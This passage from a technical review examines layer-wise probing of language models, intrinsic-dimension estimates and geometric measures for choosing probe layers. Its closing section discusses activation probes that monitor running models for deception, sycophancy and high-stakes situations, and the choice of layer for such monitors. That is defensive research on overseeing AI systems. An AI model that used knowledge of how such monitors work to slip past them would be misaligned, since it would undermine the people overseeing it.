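Tenney and colleagues' probe learns one set of layer weights for each task and applies it to every sentence. Niu and colleagues built a probe called GridLoc that computes new weights for each sentence, over tokens as well as layers. At each layer $\ell$, a small recurrent network reads the token vectors $H^{(\ell)}$ and gives each token $t$ a weight $a_t^{(\ell)}$. The probe uses these weights to combine the tokens into one vector per layer:

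$$a^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(w_{\text{token}} \cdot \mathrm{RNN}(H^{(\ell)})\big), \qquad \hat h^{(\ell)} = \sum_t a_t^{(\ell)} h_t^{(\ell)}.$$

It then weights the layers in a similar way and passes the result to a classifier:

$$b = \mathrm{softmax}\big(w_{\text{layer}} \cdot \hat h^{(1)}, \dots, w_{\text{layer}} \cdot \hat h^{(L)}\big), \qquad \tilde h = \sum_\ell b_\ell\, \hat h^{(\ell)}.$$

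Niu and colleagues trained GridLoc on Jawahar and colleagues' ten tasks with 20 random seeds and recorded the weights after each of 30 rounds of training, which gave 600 readings per task. The rank correlation between a task's top layer and its level was 0.503, but only 0.134 when they excluded the surface tasks.

The layer with the highest weight varied between sentences, with a standard deviation ranging from 0.58 layers for tree depth to 2.36 for tense. This variation also depended on the random seed. For bigram shift, the standard deviation was 2.16 layers with one seed and 0.78 with another, and only the first seed produced a cluster of sentences at layer 12.

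The choice of token was much more stable. For almost every sentence, GridLoc put most weight on the same token at all layers, and that token made linguistic sense. It was the verb or its ending for tense, the subject noun for the number of the subject, and the conjunction for coordination inversion. The exception was tree depth, where the probe relied on different parts of speech at different layers. On average, prepositions got their highest weight at layer 3.2, verbs at 5.0 and nouns at 7.3. Niu and colleagues take this as evidence that different parts of speech occupy different layers of BERT, even though they belong to the same level of the pipeline.

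That reading relies heavily on attention weights. The residual stream makes it likely that several layers hold the same information. If they do, a probe can use any of them, and which one it uses may depend on the random seed. The variation between seeds then shows that the weights are a poor guide to location, and BERT itself may still have an order. This criticism also applies to Tenney and colleagues' mixing weights. The tree-depth result for prepositions has a simpler explanation too. Prepositions are few and very common, so the probe could recognise individual words such as "of" without BERT encoding the class.

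### Later encoders and large decoders

*The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review, compared where 56 probing studies found syntax easiest to extract. The middle layers stood out, but the studies typically described syntax as stronger there, not as absent elsewhere.

The best layer for a task also varies between similar models. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) compared five layers in each of two 12-layer encoders to find which best represented parts of speech and dependency labels. They combined probe accuracy with how much that accuracy fell when they subtracted a category's average vector. For English, the best layer for both tasks was layer 3 in RoBERTa and layer 9 in the multilingual XLM-R. For Greek, XLM-R represented parts of speech best at layer 12 and dependencies best at layer 9, the reverse of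 the pipeline order.

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, extended the comparison to six languages and 25 models, from the original BERT to decoders such as Llama 3.1 8B. At every layer, they trained a linear probe and a small non-linear one to predict a word's lexeme (the base form that "walk" and "walked" share) and its inflection (such as past tense or plural).

Inflection stayed easy to extract at all depths. Linear probes were about 90% to 100% accurate in English throughout, and selectivity was high, at 0.4 to 0.6 across models and languages. Lexeme accuracy started at 80% to 100% in English and fell with depth, most steeply in encoders and least in large decoders. The drop was largest in Turkish, from 95% to 25%. Li and Subramani suggest that models retain grammatical features because these constrain the form of the output, while the word's identity fades as its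 vector incorporates context.

Selectivity for lexemes was close to zero at every depth, which Li and Subramani take as a sign that the early accuracy comes mostly from surface correlations. But their control task gives each word form an arbitrary label, and the lexeme is itself an almost arbitrary label for a word form, so accuracy on the two tasks was never likely to differ much. Li and Subramani also note that lexemes have many more classes than inflections and that probes make most of their errors on rare words, so the decline may partly reflect a harder task.

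*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about the decline. It used linear probes to recover the input token at each layer and tested sentence vectors from the same layers on standard benchmarks. The results did not change steadily with depth, and the paper warns against describing the layers as a smooth progression from words to meaning.

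The most direct comparison of syntax and meaning in a very large decoder is *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026). Acevedo, Laio and Baroni studied DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, without training a probe. They paired about 2,000 sentences with paraphrases and with "syntax twins", which have the same sequence of parts of speech but a different meaning. For example, "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" has the twin "A clever fox hid behind a bush". Their measure tests whether sentences that are close neighbours have twins, or paraphrases, that are also close neighbours. It is 0 for unrelated sets and 1 when the nearest neighbours coincide.

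When Acevedo and colleagues joined the vectors of the last six tokens, similarity between syntax twins was above 0.7 at every layer. Similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers, high in the middle, and dropped clearly only at the last layer. Two smaller decoders, Qwen2-7B and Gemma3-12B, showed the same pattern. In these models, information about meaning thus builds up with depth, but it does not replace information about syntax.

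The materials explain some of this contrast. Syntax twins have the same kinds of word in the same order, which a model can detect from its first layer, while paraphrases differ in wording and word order. Matching sentences this way is also a much weaker test of syntax than recovering their trees, as the structural probe does. The contrast also depends partly on the readout, because averaging the token vectors instead of joining them made syntax twins less similar and paraphrases more similar.

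The meaning of single words can appear much earlier. According to *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026), Liu and colleagues tested in 2024 whether Llama 2, a decoder, represents a word such as "bank" differently when its sense changes. Information about a word's sense peaked around layers 6 to 8 of 32, whereas in encoders the later layers are typically more informative.

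*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) used practical tasks instead of grammar. Besides image models, the study probed nine decoders from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on 24 text-classification tasks in 31 languages. It compared the residual stream, the usual place to probe, with seven other points inside each layer, averaging over tokens. Probes worked best 50% to 70% of the way through the network, and in eight of the nine decoders the best point was the normalised vector that enters the MLP block.

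Moving from the last layer to 60% depth raised accuracy by only about half a percentage point in the residual stream, but by 2.4 points in the normalised vector. Normalisation mostly rescales what is already in the stream, so the larger gain probably comes from easier extraction rather than new information. Measuring only the residual stream can therefore underestimate how useful a layer is. Odonnat and colleagues chose the best layer by average accuracy over all 24 tasks, so their result is evidence that middle layers are generally useful, not that each task has its own layers. Factual answers seem to emerge later, since in *The Shape of Wisdom* they became clear only after the first half to two thirds of the network.

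### What survives, and how to test the rest

The evidence suggests that the information easiest to extract changes gradually from layer to layer. In BERT, sentence length and word content are easiest to extract in the lower layers, and labels that depend on more context tend to need more layers. Larger models also combine words into sentence meaning over the first half of the network. There is little good evidence for the stronger claim that syntax and semantics each have their own layers in a fixed order, because the tasks used to test them also differ in difficulty, number of labels and the distance between the relevant words.

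A better experiment would compare a syntactic and a semantic label for the same pair of words. In these four sentences, "Mary" is always two words from "pushed":

| Sentence | Is Mary the subject? | Does Mary push or get pushed? |
|---|---|---|
| Mary had pushed John | yes | pushes |
| Mary was pushed by John | yes | gets pushed |
| John was pushed by Mary | no | pushes |
| John had pushed poor Mary | no | gets pushed |

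Both labels have two values, and neither predicts the other. Since word order reveals the subject here, the full set should include clauses such as "John, whom Mary had pushed", where both the subject and the object come before the verb. Researchers could vary the distance, repeat the design with dozens of other pairs of labels, and measure each layer's description length in both encoders and decoders. If there is a pipeline, the syntactic label should become easy to extract at a lower layer than the semantic one, at every distance and for most pairs of labels. If the two kinds of information develop in parallel, neither should consistently come first.

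## Whether intrinsic-dimension estimates measure dimension

The claim that a language model first expands and then compresses its representations depends on estimates of intrinsic dimension (ID) that rise over the early layers and fall later. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer argue that the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next, so the estimates must reflect something else. Their proof applies directly to image networks measured a whole layer at a time, but it needs a qualification for most language studies, which measure a single vector per text.

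### Why a layer cannot add dimensions

Bending, folding or stretching a sheet of paper leaves it two-dimensional. Squashing it onto a line would lower its dimension, but no amount of stretching turns it into a solid block. The mathematical condition is that the map $f$ is Lipschitz, which means that some constant $L$ limits how much it can stretch any distance:

$$\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert \le L\,\lVert x-y\rVert.$$

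Continuity alone would not be enough, since a Peano curve maps a line continuously onto a whole square.

Schulte and Rügamer work mainly with the pointwise dimension, the quantity that TwoNN, GRIDE and Levina and Bickel's method all aim to estimate. If $\mu(B(x,r))$ is the share of the data within distance $r$ of a point $x$, the dimension at $x$ is

$$d(x)=\lim_{r\to 0}\frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}.$$

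On a flat sheet, halving the radius around a point leaves a quarter of the data, so the share of data within $r$ shrinks like $r^2$ and the limit that defines the dimension is 2. A Lipschitz map $f$ with constant $L$ sends every point within $r$ of $x$ to a point within $Lr$ of $f(x)$, so the share of data within $Lr$ of $f(x)$ is at least the share within $r$ of $x$. If the share near $x$ shrinks like $r^d$, the share near $f(x)$ shrinks no faster, so the new dimension is at most $d$.

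Linear maps, the usual activation functions, normalisation and residual additions are all Lipschitz. Standard attention is not Lipschitz in general, but it is on bounded inputs. Schulte and Rügamer therefore conclude that dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next, much as information cannot increase under the data processing inequality. They prove the same for the Hausdorff dimension, another standard definition, and for data spread over several separate surfaces.

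Yet Schulte and Rügamer did find the usual early increase in estimated dimension in the last-token vectors of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, using 10,000 Wikipedia prompts. The estimates also rose in convolutional image networks, even when measured on one class of images at a time.

Researchers often treat intrinsic-dimension estimates as lower bounds on the true value, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) does. But lower bounds alone don't establish which of two layers has the higher dimension. Estimates of 10 and 30 would be valid lower bounds for true dimensions of 60 and 40, but they would rank the layers in the wrong order.

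### The last token is only part of the layer

The theorem assumes that each layer computes its measured points only from those of the previous layer. This holds for a convolutional network when researchers measure all of a layer's activations. In a decoder, however, the last token's new vector also depends on the vectors of all the earlier tokens. Schulte and Rügamer mention this when they explain why studies use the last token, but they apply their theorem to that token without discussing the consequence. For a transformer, the theorem bounds the joint dimension of the vectors at all positions, but the dimension of the last token alone can rise as attention brings in context.

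Joshi and colleagues' multiple-choice prompts, for example, all ended with "Answer:". Before the first layer, the final token has the same vector in every prompt of the same length, so these vectors form a single point with dimension 0. If the questions vary in 30 independent ways, the vectors of all tokens taken together could have dimension 30 at every layer, while the last token's dimension rises from 0 to 30. The dimension of the mean over all tokens can also rise in this way, because a layer does not compute its mean from the previous layer's mean alone. So can that of the classification token in the vision transformers that Schulte and Rügamer tested, which starts out identical for every image.

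Part of the early rise in language models could therefore be real. The qualification removes the contradiction without showing that the estimates are accurate.

A second result avoids this gap. There are countably many finite prompts, so a deterministic language model can produce only countably many vectors at any layer. Such a set has dimension zero, because a ball of radius $r$ around any of these vectors contains at least that vector's own share $c$ of the data, and $\log c/\log r$ goes to zero as $r$ shrinks. By this definition, the true ID of text representations is zero at every layer, both for the last token and for the whole layer, so every positive estimate is wrong.

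The result is correct, but it shows mainly that the strict definition is of little use for text. A beach consists of separate grains, and it is still reasonable to call its surface two-dimensional at the scale of a footprint. For text representations, dimension is a useful idea only over a stated range of distances. (Schulte and Rügamer exempt images, on the grounds that pixels approximate light that varies continuously.)

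Over a fixed range of distances, a Lipschitz layer can raise the apparent dimension. If 100 points are scattered over a strip one metre long and one millimetre wide, they lie about a centimetre apart along the strip, ten times its width, so the estimate will be close to 1. Widening the strip a thousandfold is a linear map, but the points then fill a square and the estimate will be close to 2, although the exact dimension was 2 all along. A rising estimate may therefore mean that a layer has enlarged variation that was previously too small to affect the distances between neighbours. This could also happen in image networks.

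### What moves the estimates

Schulte and Rügamer also looked at how the vectors change when the estimates change. In the early layers of all three language models, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts. If two distances grow from 2 and 3 to 12 and 13, their ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.08, and all of these estimators give higher dimensions for ratios closer to 1. In later layers, the farther neighbours moved away slightly faster, and the estimates fell.

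The number of coordinates cannot explain this, because it was 4,096 at every layer. Cosine similarity cannot explain it either, because it changed little with depth, averaging about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia. The vectors got longer, closely tracking the distances between neighbours, but length alone is not an adequate explanation, because multiplying every vector by five leaves all the ratios unchanged. In the convolutional networks, the vectors generally became shorter with depth.

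The closest match was with the entropy of the variance. If $p_i$ is the fraction of the total variance along the $i$-th principal direction, the entropy is

$$S=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i.$$

The entropy is almost zero for the narrow strip and $\log 2$, or 0.69, for the square. It rose and fell with the estimated ID in the language models, and the two curves also matched closely in the image networks. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that ID profiles show how widely variance spreads across straight directions. Their evidence is that the curves look alike, and they did not run an experiment that changes one quantity while holding the other fixed. The two kinds of measure can also diverge, as ID and the participation ratio, another measure of that spread, did for Pythia in Cheng and Antonello's brain study.

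### How large the errors can be

High dimensions require enormous samples, because halving the distance between neighbours takes four times as many points in two dimensions and about a million times as many in 20. Points near the edge of the data also tend to lower the estimate, because they lack neighbours on one side, and a larger share of points lies near the edge in high dimensions. The outer tenth of a ball's radius contains 19% of its volume in two dimensions and 88% in 20. When Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points from balls of known dimension, the estimates from TwoNN and Levina and Bickel's method fell further below the true dimension as it grew.

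*A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) compared estimators on artificial datasets of 625 to 5,000 points. TwoNN and GRIDE were often accurate with as few as 625 points when the true dimension was below six. Most methods performed poorly above six, and the published peak estimates for language models are usually well above that.

Estimates can also be too high, so they can't safely be treated as lower bounds. Binnie and colleagues found that overestimates were common on sets of rotation matrices, and *Manifold-adaptive dimension estimation revisited* (2020) identifies curvature as another cause. Noise can also cause overestimates. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) added noise to artificial data at about 30% of the strength of the signal, and TwoNN greatly overestimated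 the dimension. A transformer has no such measurement noise, since the same prompt normally produces the same vectors. "Noise" in a hidden state means small variation that the researcher considers irrelevant, which is harder to identify and remove.

Using more neighbours makes an estimate less variable. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (2025) gives the variance of Levina and Bickel's estimate at one point as roughly $d^2/(k-3)$ for $k$ neighbours. In 20 dimensions, going from 10 neighbours to 100 would reduce the standard deviation from 7.6 to 2.0. But the formula assumes that the neighbourhood is flat and evenly filled, which is less likely when the neighbourhood is larger. One of the hardest datasets in Binnie and colleagues' survey was a curved ten-dimensional surface with uneven density, for which most estimators would need far more than 5,000 points.

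Chun and colleagues' main subject is a different notion of dimension. The participation ratio is a global measure, a soft count of the straight directions in which the whole cloud varies. If the variances along these directions are $v_1, v_2, \dots$, it equals

$$\gamma=\frac{(v_1+v_2+\cdots)^2}{v_1^2+v_2^2+\cdots}.$$

Ten equal variances give 10, while variances of 9 and 1 give 1.2. For $P$ inputs and $Q$ coordinates, and under assumptions that include large values of $P$, $Q$ and $\gamma$, the ordinary estimate follows

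$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{\gamma_{\text{naive}}}\right]\approx\frac1P+\frac1Q+\frac1\gamma.$$

With 4,096 coordinates and a true value of 100, this predicts an estimate of about 81 from 483 sentences and only 32 from 48.

Chun and colleagues removed most of this bias by leaving out the terms in which a sample is paired with itself. They tested Llama 3 on 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary estimate was much too low but kept the overall rise and fall across layers, although the corrected estimate showed finer detail. This result may not carry over to nearest-neighbour estimates of ID, whose errors have other causes.

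### Variation within a word and between words

The choice of neighbourhood can change what an estimate describes. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) studies nearest-neighbour intrinsic dimension (ID) in the last-token vectors of eight models. In Qwen3-8B, nouns had a higher ID than prepositions at nearly every layer, but the noun sample contained over 2,600 different words and the preposition sample about 43. With 25 words of each kind and 400 examples of each word, prepositions had the higher ID.

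To explain the reversal, they built eleven datasets of 10,000 passages, each cut off at a noun. The number of different nouns ranged from 1 to 10,000. Suppose that a dataset has $N$ passages and $n$ nouns, so that each noun ends $m=N/n$ of them, and let $K$ be the rank of the farther of the two neighbours that GRIDE compares. Vectors for the same word tend to cluster. If $K<m$, both neighbours can belong to the same word, and the estimate describes how that word's vector varies with context. If $K\ge 2m$, both must belong to other words, and the estimate describes how the words are arranged. The transition begins at

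$$K=m,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n=\frac{N}{K}.$$

The comparison of nouns and prepositions used $K=128$. Prepositions had about 233 examples each on average and nouns about four, so the first comparison was largely between variation within prepositions and variation between nouns. In the matched samples, both estimates measure variation within words.

The formula, which has no fitted parameters, predicted the transition in all eight models and for values of $K$ from 16 to 512. Datasets with fewer nouns had the higher ID on one side of the transition and the lower ID on the other. The clustering assumption held best in the early and middle layers, where almost all of a vector's neighbours shared its word. In the last layers of the most varied datasets, that share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4, still far above chance. For datasets at the transition, the late change produced a second, sharp peak in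 ID, which Osman and colleagues consider an artefact.

Their result complicates the main evidence for the ID peak. Cheng and colleagues estimated ID from 10,000 sequences at a time, usually with the 64th-nearest neighbour as the farther neighbour. A word like "the" ends far more than 64 of these sequences, while most nouns end fewer than 64, so their estimates probably mix the two kinds of variation. No one has tested whether this mixing contributes to the second peak they found near the output. Their contrast between real and shuffled text is less likely to be affected, because shuffling a corpus leaves the frequencies of the final words nearly unchanged.

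### Keeping the profile without the dimension

Defenders of ID can accept most of this and reply that a biased estimate may still be a reproducible signature. The peak in the middle layers is much weaker for shuffled text and early in training. Baroni and colleagues found the peak in three other models, and Osman and colleagues found it within and between words. Schulte and Rügamer also accept that these consistent profiles reflect something important about the geometry.

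Given this reply, researchers can still use ID to compare the shapes of profiles or to choose a layer, provided the comparison is fair. Baroni and colleagues took this approach when they compared nested and coordinated sentences that used nearly the same words and all ended in a present participle. They relied on the profiles rather than the absolute values, which they suspected were lower for their ambiguous sentences partly because that dataset was smaller.

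On this reply, an estimated ID of 40 no longer shows that a layer has 40 degrees of freedom. The reply also weakens explanations that depend on dimension itself, such as Cheng and colleagues' proposal that a model needs many dimensions to keep many features available. The map turned the strip into a square by enlarging variation that was already there, without adding any feature. Likewise, ID may fall because some variation has become relatively small, rather than because the model has discarded it.

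To show that a profile is more than an effect of sampling, a study should report:

- the readout, the number of points, and estimates from smaller random subsets
- estimates for a wide range of neighbour counts, and for artificial data of known dimension with the same number of points
- the number of different final tokens in each dataset, and the fraction of neighbours that share a token at each layer
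- the entropy or participation ratio of the same vectors
- profiles for shuffled text and for the same model with random weights

Schulte and Rügamer propose another minimum test, in which a reliable estimate should never rise across Lipschitz layers. This is reasonable for measurements of a whole layer, but it could reject an accurate estimator applied to last-token vectors, because their dimension can rise as they take in context.

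## Whether geometry adds anything to probing

Even an exact measurement of a layer's dimension would add little if labelled probes already gave the same information. A constructed example shows that probe accuracy can miss a large change in shape, although other tests that use the same labels can detect it. Most comparisons of geometry and probing test whether geometry can find the best layer to probe. So far it has had modest success, mainly in encoders.

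### Same accuracy, different shape

Suppose hidden states have 20 independent coordinates and belong to two equally common classes. The first coordinate is 1 in one class and −1 in the other, so its variance is 1. Each of the other 19 contains normally distributed noise with mean zero and a variance of 1 in layer A and 0.01 in layer B. In both layers, a linear probe can classify every state correctly from the sign of the first coordinate.

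The participation ratio, the soft count of straight directions in which the points vary, is very different in the two layers:

$$\gamma_A=\frac{20^2}{20}=20,\qquad \gamma_B=\frac{(1+19\times 0.01)^2}{1+19\times 0.01^2}\approx 1.4.$$

This difference matters in practice. Suppose a classifier has one labelled example of each class and assigns every new point to the nearer example. It would be right only about 60% of the time in layer A, where noise mostly determines which example is nearer, but almost always in layer B.

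But the participation ratio does not show which property stands out. If the classes in layer B depended on the sign of the second coordinate instead, the vectors and their ratio would stay the same. A linear probe could still learn the classes, but the classifier with two examples would be right only about 53% of the time. Shuffling the labels would also leave the ratio at 1.4.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) describes a real case of this. The method starts from pairs of sentences, one true and one false, and takes the difference $d_i$ between the two hidden states in each pair. It then finds the axis along which these differences are largest, which depends only on

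$$\sum_i d_i d_i^\top.$$

Swapping the labels in a pair turns $d_i$ into $-d_i$ and leaves the product unchanged. Permuting the labels within pairs therefore did not change the axis, while the test scores fell to near chance. The method requires labels only to decide which end of the axis means "true" and to score the result. It still relies on human guidance, because someone had to pair the sentences.

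Labels can also reveal the difference between layers A and B if researchers use them differently, as in the test with two examples. Voita and Titov's online code should also be shorter for layer B, because an ordinary probe would need fewer examples there, though this advantage disappears if the probe first rescales every coordinate to the same variance. Curves of accuracy against the number of training examples could therefore show a change that curves of final accuracy can miss. This counts against the strong reading of Joshi and colleagues' claim, that no set of probe curves could reveal how representations reorganise.

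### Measures that disagree

Geometric studies use several other measures. Effective rank also counts directions, but it starts from the singular values $\sigma_i$, which for centred data are proportional to the standard deviations along the principal directions:

$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}.$$

If $k$ directions vary equally and the rest do not vary, the effective rank is $k$. Anisotropy is the average cosine similarity between the hidden states of randomly chosen texts. It is close to 1 when all the hidden states point in nearly the same direction, and 0 when they have no common direction. The same change can affect these measures very differently, as the two constructed layers show.

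| Measure | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best linear probe | 100% | 100% |
| Participation ratio | 20 | 1.4 |
| Effective rank | 20 | 13 |
| Intrinsic dimension within a class | 19 | 19 |
| Anisotropy | 0 | 0 |

The participation ratio falls furthest because it squares the variances, which gives the largest variance much more influence. Intrinsic dimension does not change, because every distance within a class shrinks tenfold and the ratios between distances stay the same. Saying that a layer has "compressed" its representations therefore means little without saying which measure was used.

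Curvature is the average angle by which the path through successive tokens' hidden states turns within a single layer, whereas Pandey and colleagues' path measures follow a prompt from layer to layer. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) found that average curvature in GPT-2 XL fell to a minimum around layer 23 of 48. Near that layer, the curvature at a token also best predicted how uncertain the model was about the next token. A probe for parts of speech would not reveal this relationship, although researchers could train another probe to predict the uncertainty directly.

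### Shape and task performance by depth

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested the layers of several language models on 32 tasks, including classification, clustering and judging sentence similarity. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, by an average of 2% to 16%. The best layer was often around the middle of the network.

Skean and colleagues then compared these scores with several label-free measures in Pythia-410M, a small decoder. All the measures were strongly related to task performance, especially DiME, which tests whether two copies of a prompt with different random typos have similar vectors. The main results use a correlation that doesn't show direction, but they also report rank correlations, which were negative for every measure except one. Layers with better task scores therefore tended to have lower entropy and curvature.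 In BERT, two other measures were most strongly related to task performance.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Pythia-410M has 24 layers, and neighbouring layers have similar values, so there are far fewer than 24 independent observations. Any quantity that rises or falls in the middle of the network will correlate with performance that peaks there. To show that geometry adds something, a study would have to predict performance better from shape and depth together than from depth alone.

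*Where Should Diffusion Enter a Language Model?* (2026) tested whether geometry adds information beyond layer depth, though not for probing. It used each layer's geometry to predict how hard it was to replace the hidden states there. For Llama 3.1 8B, geometry reduced the prediction error by 28.4% compared with a curve based on depth alone. In a more restricted analysis, adding geometry reduced the error by 14.1% for Llama but increased it by 3.9% for Qwen3-8B. Geometry can therefore improve on depth alone, but it did not do so consistently for Qwen3-8B.

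Skean and colleagues attribute the success of middle layers to compression. In Pythia, the entropy of the variance among a prompt's tokens drops in the middle of the network, which they interpret as the model discarding noise. Cheng and colleagues instead credit the middle layers' high intrinsic dimension, which they also measured in Pythia models. Both measurements can be right because, as in layer B, a few directions can hold most of the variance while the local dimension stays high. But the two explanations conflict, and a correlation with depth is not enough to choose between them.

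Skean and colleagues also present entropy as a common basis for the other measures, but one of their theorems has a mistake. They claim that effective rank can never exceed the exponential of the entropy, yet in layer B the effective rank is 13 and the exponential of the entropy is 2.5. The inequality runs the other way because their entropy uses squared singular values, which are more uneven than the singular values themselves. The mistake doesn't affect the measured correlations, but it removes one of the theoretical links between entropy and rank.

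Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, compared whole models instead of layers. They related label-free measures to accuracy for 260 vision models on six datasets. Intrinsic dimension predicted accuracy most reliably, but how reliable each measure was depended on the model's architecture and training objective.

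One result from Arputharaj and colleagues shows how comparisons between geometry and probes can mislead. The condition number, which is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, seemed to predict the accuracy of a linear probe, but the relationship vanished when they classified each image by its nearest neighbours instead. A high condition number can make the least-squares method behind their linear probe unstable even when the vectors are informative, so the measure had mostly predicted a weakness of the fitting method rather than the quality of the representation.

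### Choosing a layer without labels

If geometry could identify the best layer, researchers would not have to train a probe on every one. In an early attempt at this, Valeriani and colleagues proposed a rule for protein models that picks the layer at the first low point after the ID peak. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Reading Between the Layers*, with 25 text models and 13 datasets.

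They first used labels to find where probes worked best. When the readout was the mean of all tokens, the best layer was in the first third of the network in 61.1% of runs. When it was the classification token, the best layer was in the last third in 66.8%. These figures are not fully comparable, because the team used the mean only for classification tasks but the classification token for all kinds of task. The difference remains among classification tasks alone, where 88 of the 144 runs with the mean peaked in the first third, compared with at most 27 of the 107 runs with the classification token. This is probably because the mean already contains evidence from individual words in the early layers, while that evidence reaches the classification token only through attention.

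Batra and colleagues then built the Stable Geometry Index, which scores each layer without labels:

$$G_\ell=R_\ell+C_\ell+S_\ell+P_\ell.$$

$R_\ell$ is higher when a simple power law fits the layer's singular values badly, and $C_\ell$ is higher when the effective rank is high. $S_\ell$ is higher when the condition number is low and the intrinsic dimension is high. The last term depends only on relative depth $d_\ell$, which runs from 0 to 1. It is a rescaled version of $d_\ell^4(1-d_\ell)$, which peaks at $d_\ell=0.8$, so it raises the index most for layers about four fifths of the way through the network, whatever their geometry.

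The table compares the index with simpler rules on 383 test cases from 12 encoders. The gain is the average change in task score, in percentage points, from using the chosen layer instead of the last one.

| Rule for choosing the layer | Gain over last layer | Choice among the three best layers |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Geometry Index | 1.20 | 51.7% |
| Index without the depth term | 0.73 | 44.9% |
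| Effective rank | 0.45 | 42.8% |
| Last layer | 0.00 | 38.9% |
| Participation ratio | −0.71 | 40.7% |
| Low anisotropy | −0.88 | 39.4% |
| Intrinsic dimension | −0.90 | 34.7% |
| Best layer, found with labels | 3.00 | 100% |

The index recovers 40% of the possible gain. Intrinsic dimension alone does worse than always taking the last layer, on both measures. The layer with the highest intrinsic dimension is therefore a poor default choice for a probe on an encoder. This is consistent with intrinsic dimension's success with vision models, where it was used to predict which of 260 image models were better rather than to find the best layer in one text model.

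The depth term accounts for 0.47 of the 1.20 points. It doesn't dominate the choice of layer, since the index picked one in the first fifth of the network in 84 cases, and those choices gained the most, 2.30 points on average. But the main comparison lacks an obvious baseline, a rule that always takes the layer at 80% depth, so the remaining 0.73 points are the better estimate of what shape contributes. Even this figure may be too high, because although Batra and colleagues fitted no coefficients, they chose the terms and exponents, and they compared alternative formulas on the same 383 cases.

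They also found that the chosen layer outperformed a mix of all layers with learned weights, scoring 0.697 against 0.683 on a matched set of 191 cases. The mix is a weak baseline, however, because the last layer alone scored 0.692. A researcher with labels would more likely train a probe on every layer and keep the best on validation data. The index needs less compute than that, since computing the geometry took about 2.2 GPU-hours in the whole study and training the probes took about 50.

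Results for decoders were much weaker. Across 48 cases, the index gained 0.11 points out of a possible 1.60. All involved multiple-choice questions, the kind of task on which Joshi and colleagues based their account of how geometry changes before a decision. The four decoders had at most half a billion parameters and may have been too weak at such questions for any layer to stand out. In a further test on a decoder with 4 billion parameters, the index gained an average of 0.89 points, but there were only six results.

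*Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) combines geometry with labels. Its method adds layers one at a time, choosing those that explain something about the labels that the earlier layers don't and whose geometry should make a probe more stable. This is a more natural use of geometry than replacing labels with it, because the labels specify the property of interest and geometry only has to indicate how easily a probe can learn it.

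### Where a concept's direction settles

A probe's direction can change between layers even if its accuracy does not. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) tracks the directions of 17 concepts, such as deception, sentiment and plurality, through the layers of 29 models. A concept's direction at each layer is the mean hidden state of about 250 sentences that express it minus the mean for matched sentences meant not to express it, with the difference scaled to length 1.

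Henry divided each network into zones around the layers where the two groups of sentences were furthest apart relative to their spread. The concept's directions at the first and last layers of a zone had an average cosine similarity of 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees. Sampling error explains only a small part of this difference, because two halves of the same data gave directions with a similarity of about 0.97. However, that check used the layer where the groups were furthest apart, and estimates at the start of a zone are probably noisier.

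Henry proposed waiting until the direction has settled, then taking it from the last layer of a zone and using it at the next layer, if there is one. To judge a probe, he removed its direction from the hidden states and measured how well the model still separated the two groups at its final layer. In 341 of 493 cases (69%), removing the settled direction reduced this separation more than removing the direction from the layer where separation was greatest.

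That comparison favoured the settled direction, because it came from a later layer and the model had fewer layers left to rebuild the distinction before the final measurement. Henry therefore compared it with directions from other layers at a similar depth. An earlier version of the paper reported that the settled direction won 88% of these comparisons, but Henry had removed it at several layers and the control at only one. In the August 2026 revision, which removed both at equal numbers of layers, the settled direction won 263 of 493 comparisons (53%), which is indistinguishable from chance. Henry withdrew the earlier claim and attributes the advantage to depth.

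The rotation is still a useful finding, and accuracy curves would miss it. Two layers may have equally accurate probes that point in nearly perpendicular directions, so a probe trained on one layer may fail on the other. Researchers could also discover this without geometry by testing each layer's probe on the other layers.

### Choosing a layer for a monitor

The choice of layer matters when developers use a probe to monitor a running model. The probe reads hidden states that the model computes anyway, so it can flag signs of deception, for example, with a fraction of the compute that a second model would need to read the text. A probe on a poorly chosen layer would miss more cases or raise more false alarms.

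The best layer depends on what the monitor has to detect. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to detect deception, sycophancy and high-stakes situations, such as a user asking about a dam that might fail. They found that the best layer depended on the data as well as the behaviour. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) used layer 31 of 80 (39% depth) in Llama 3.3 70B to detect high-stakes situations. Both studies chose their layers by cross-validation, training probes on part of the labelled data and testing them on the rest.

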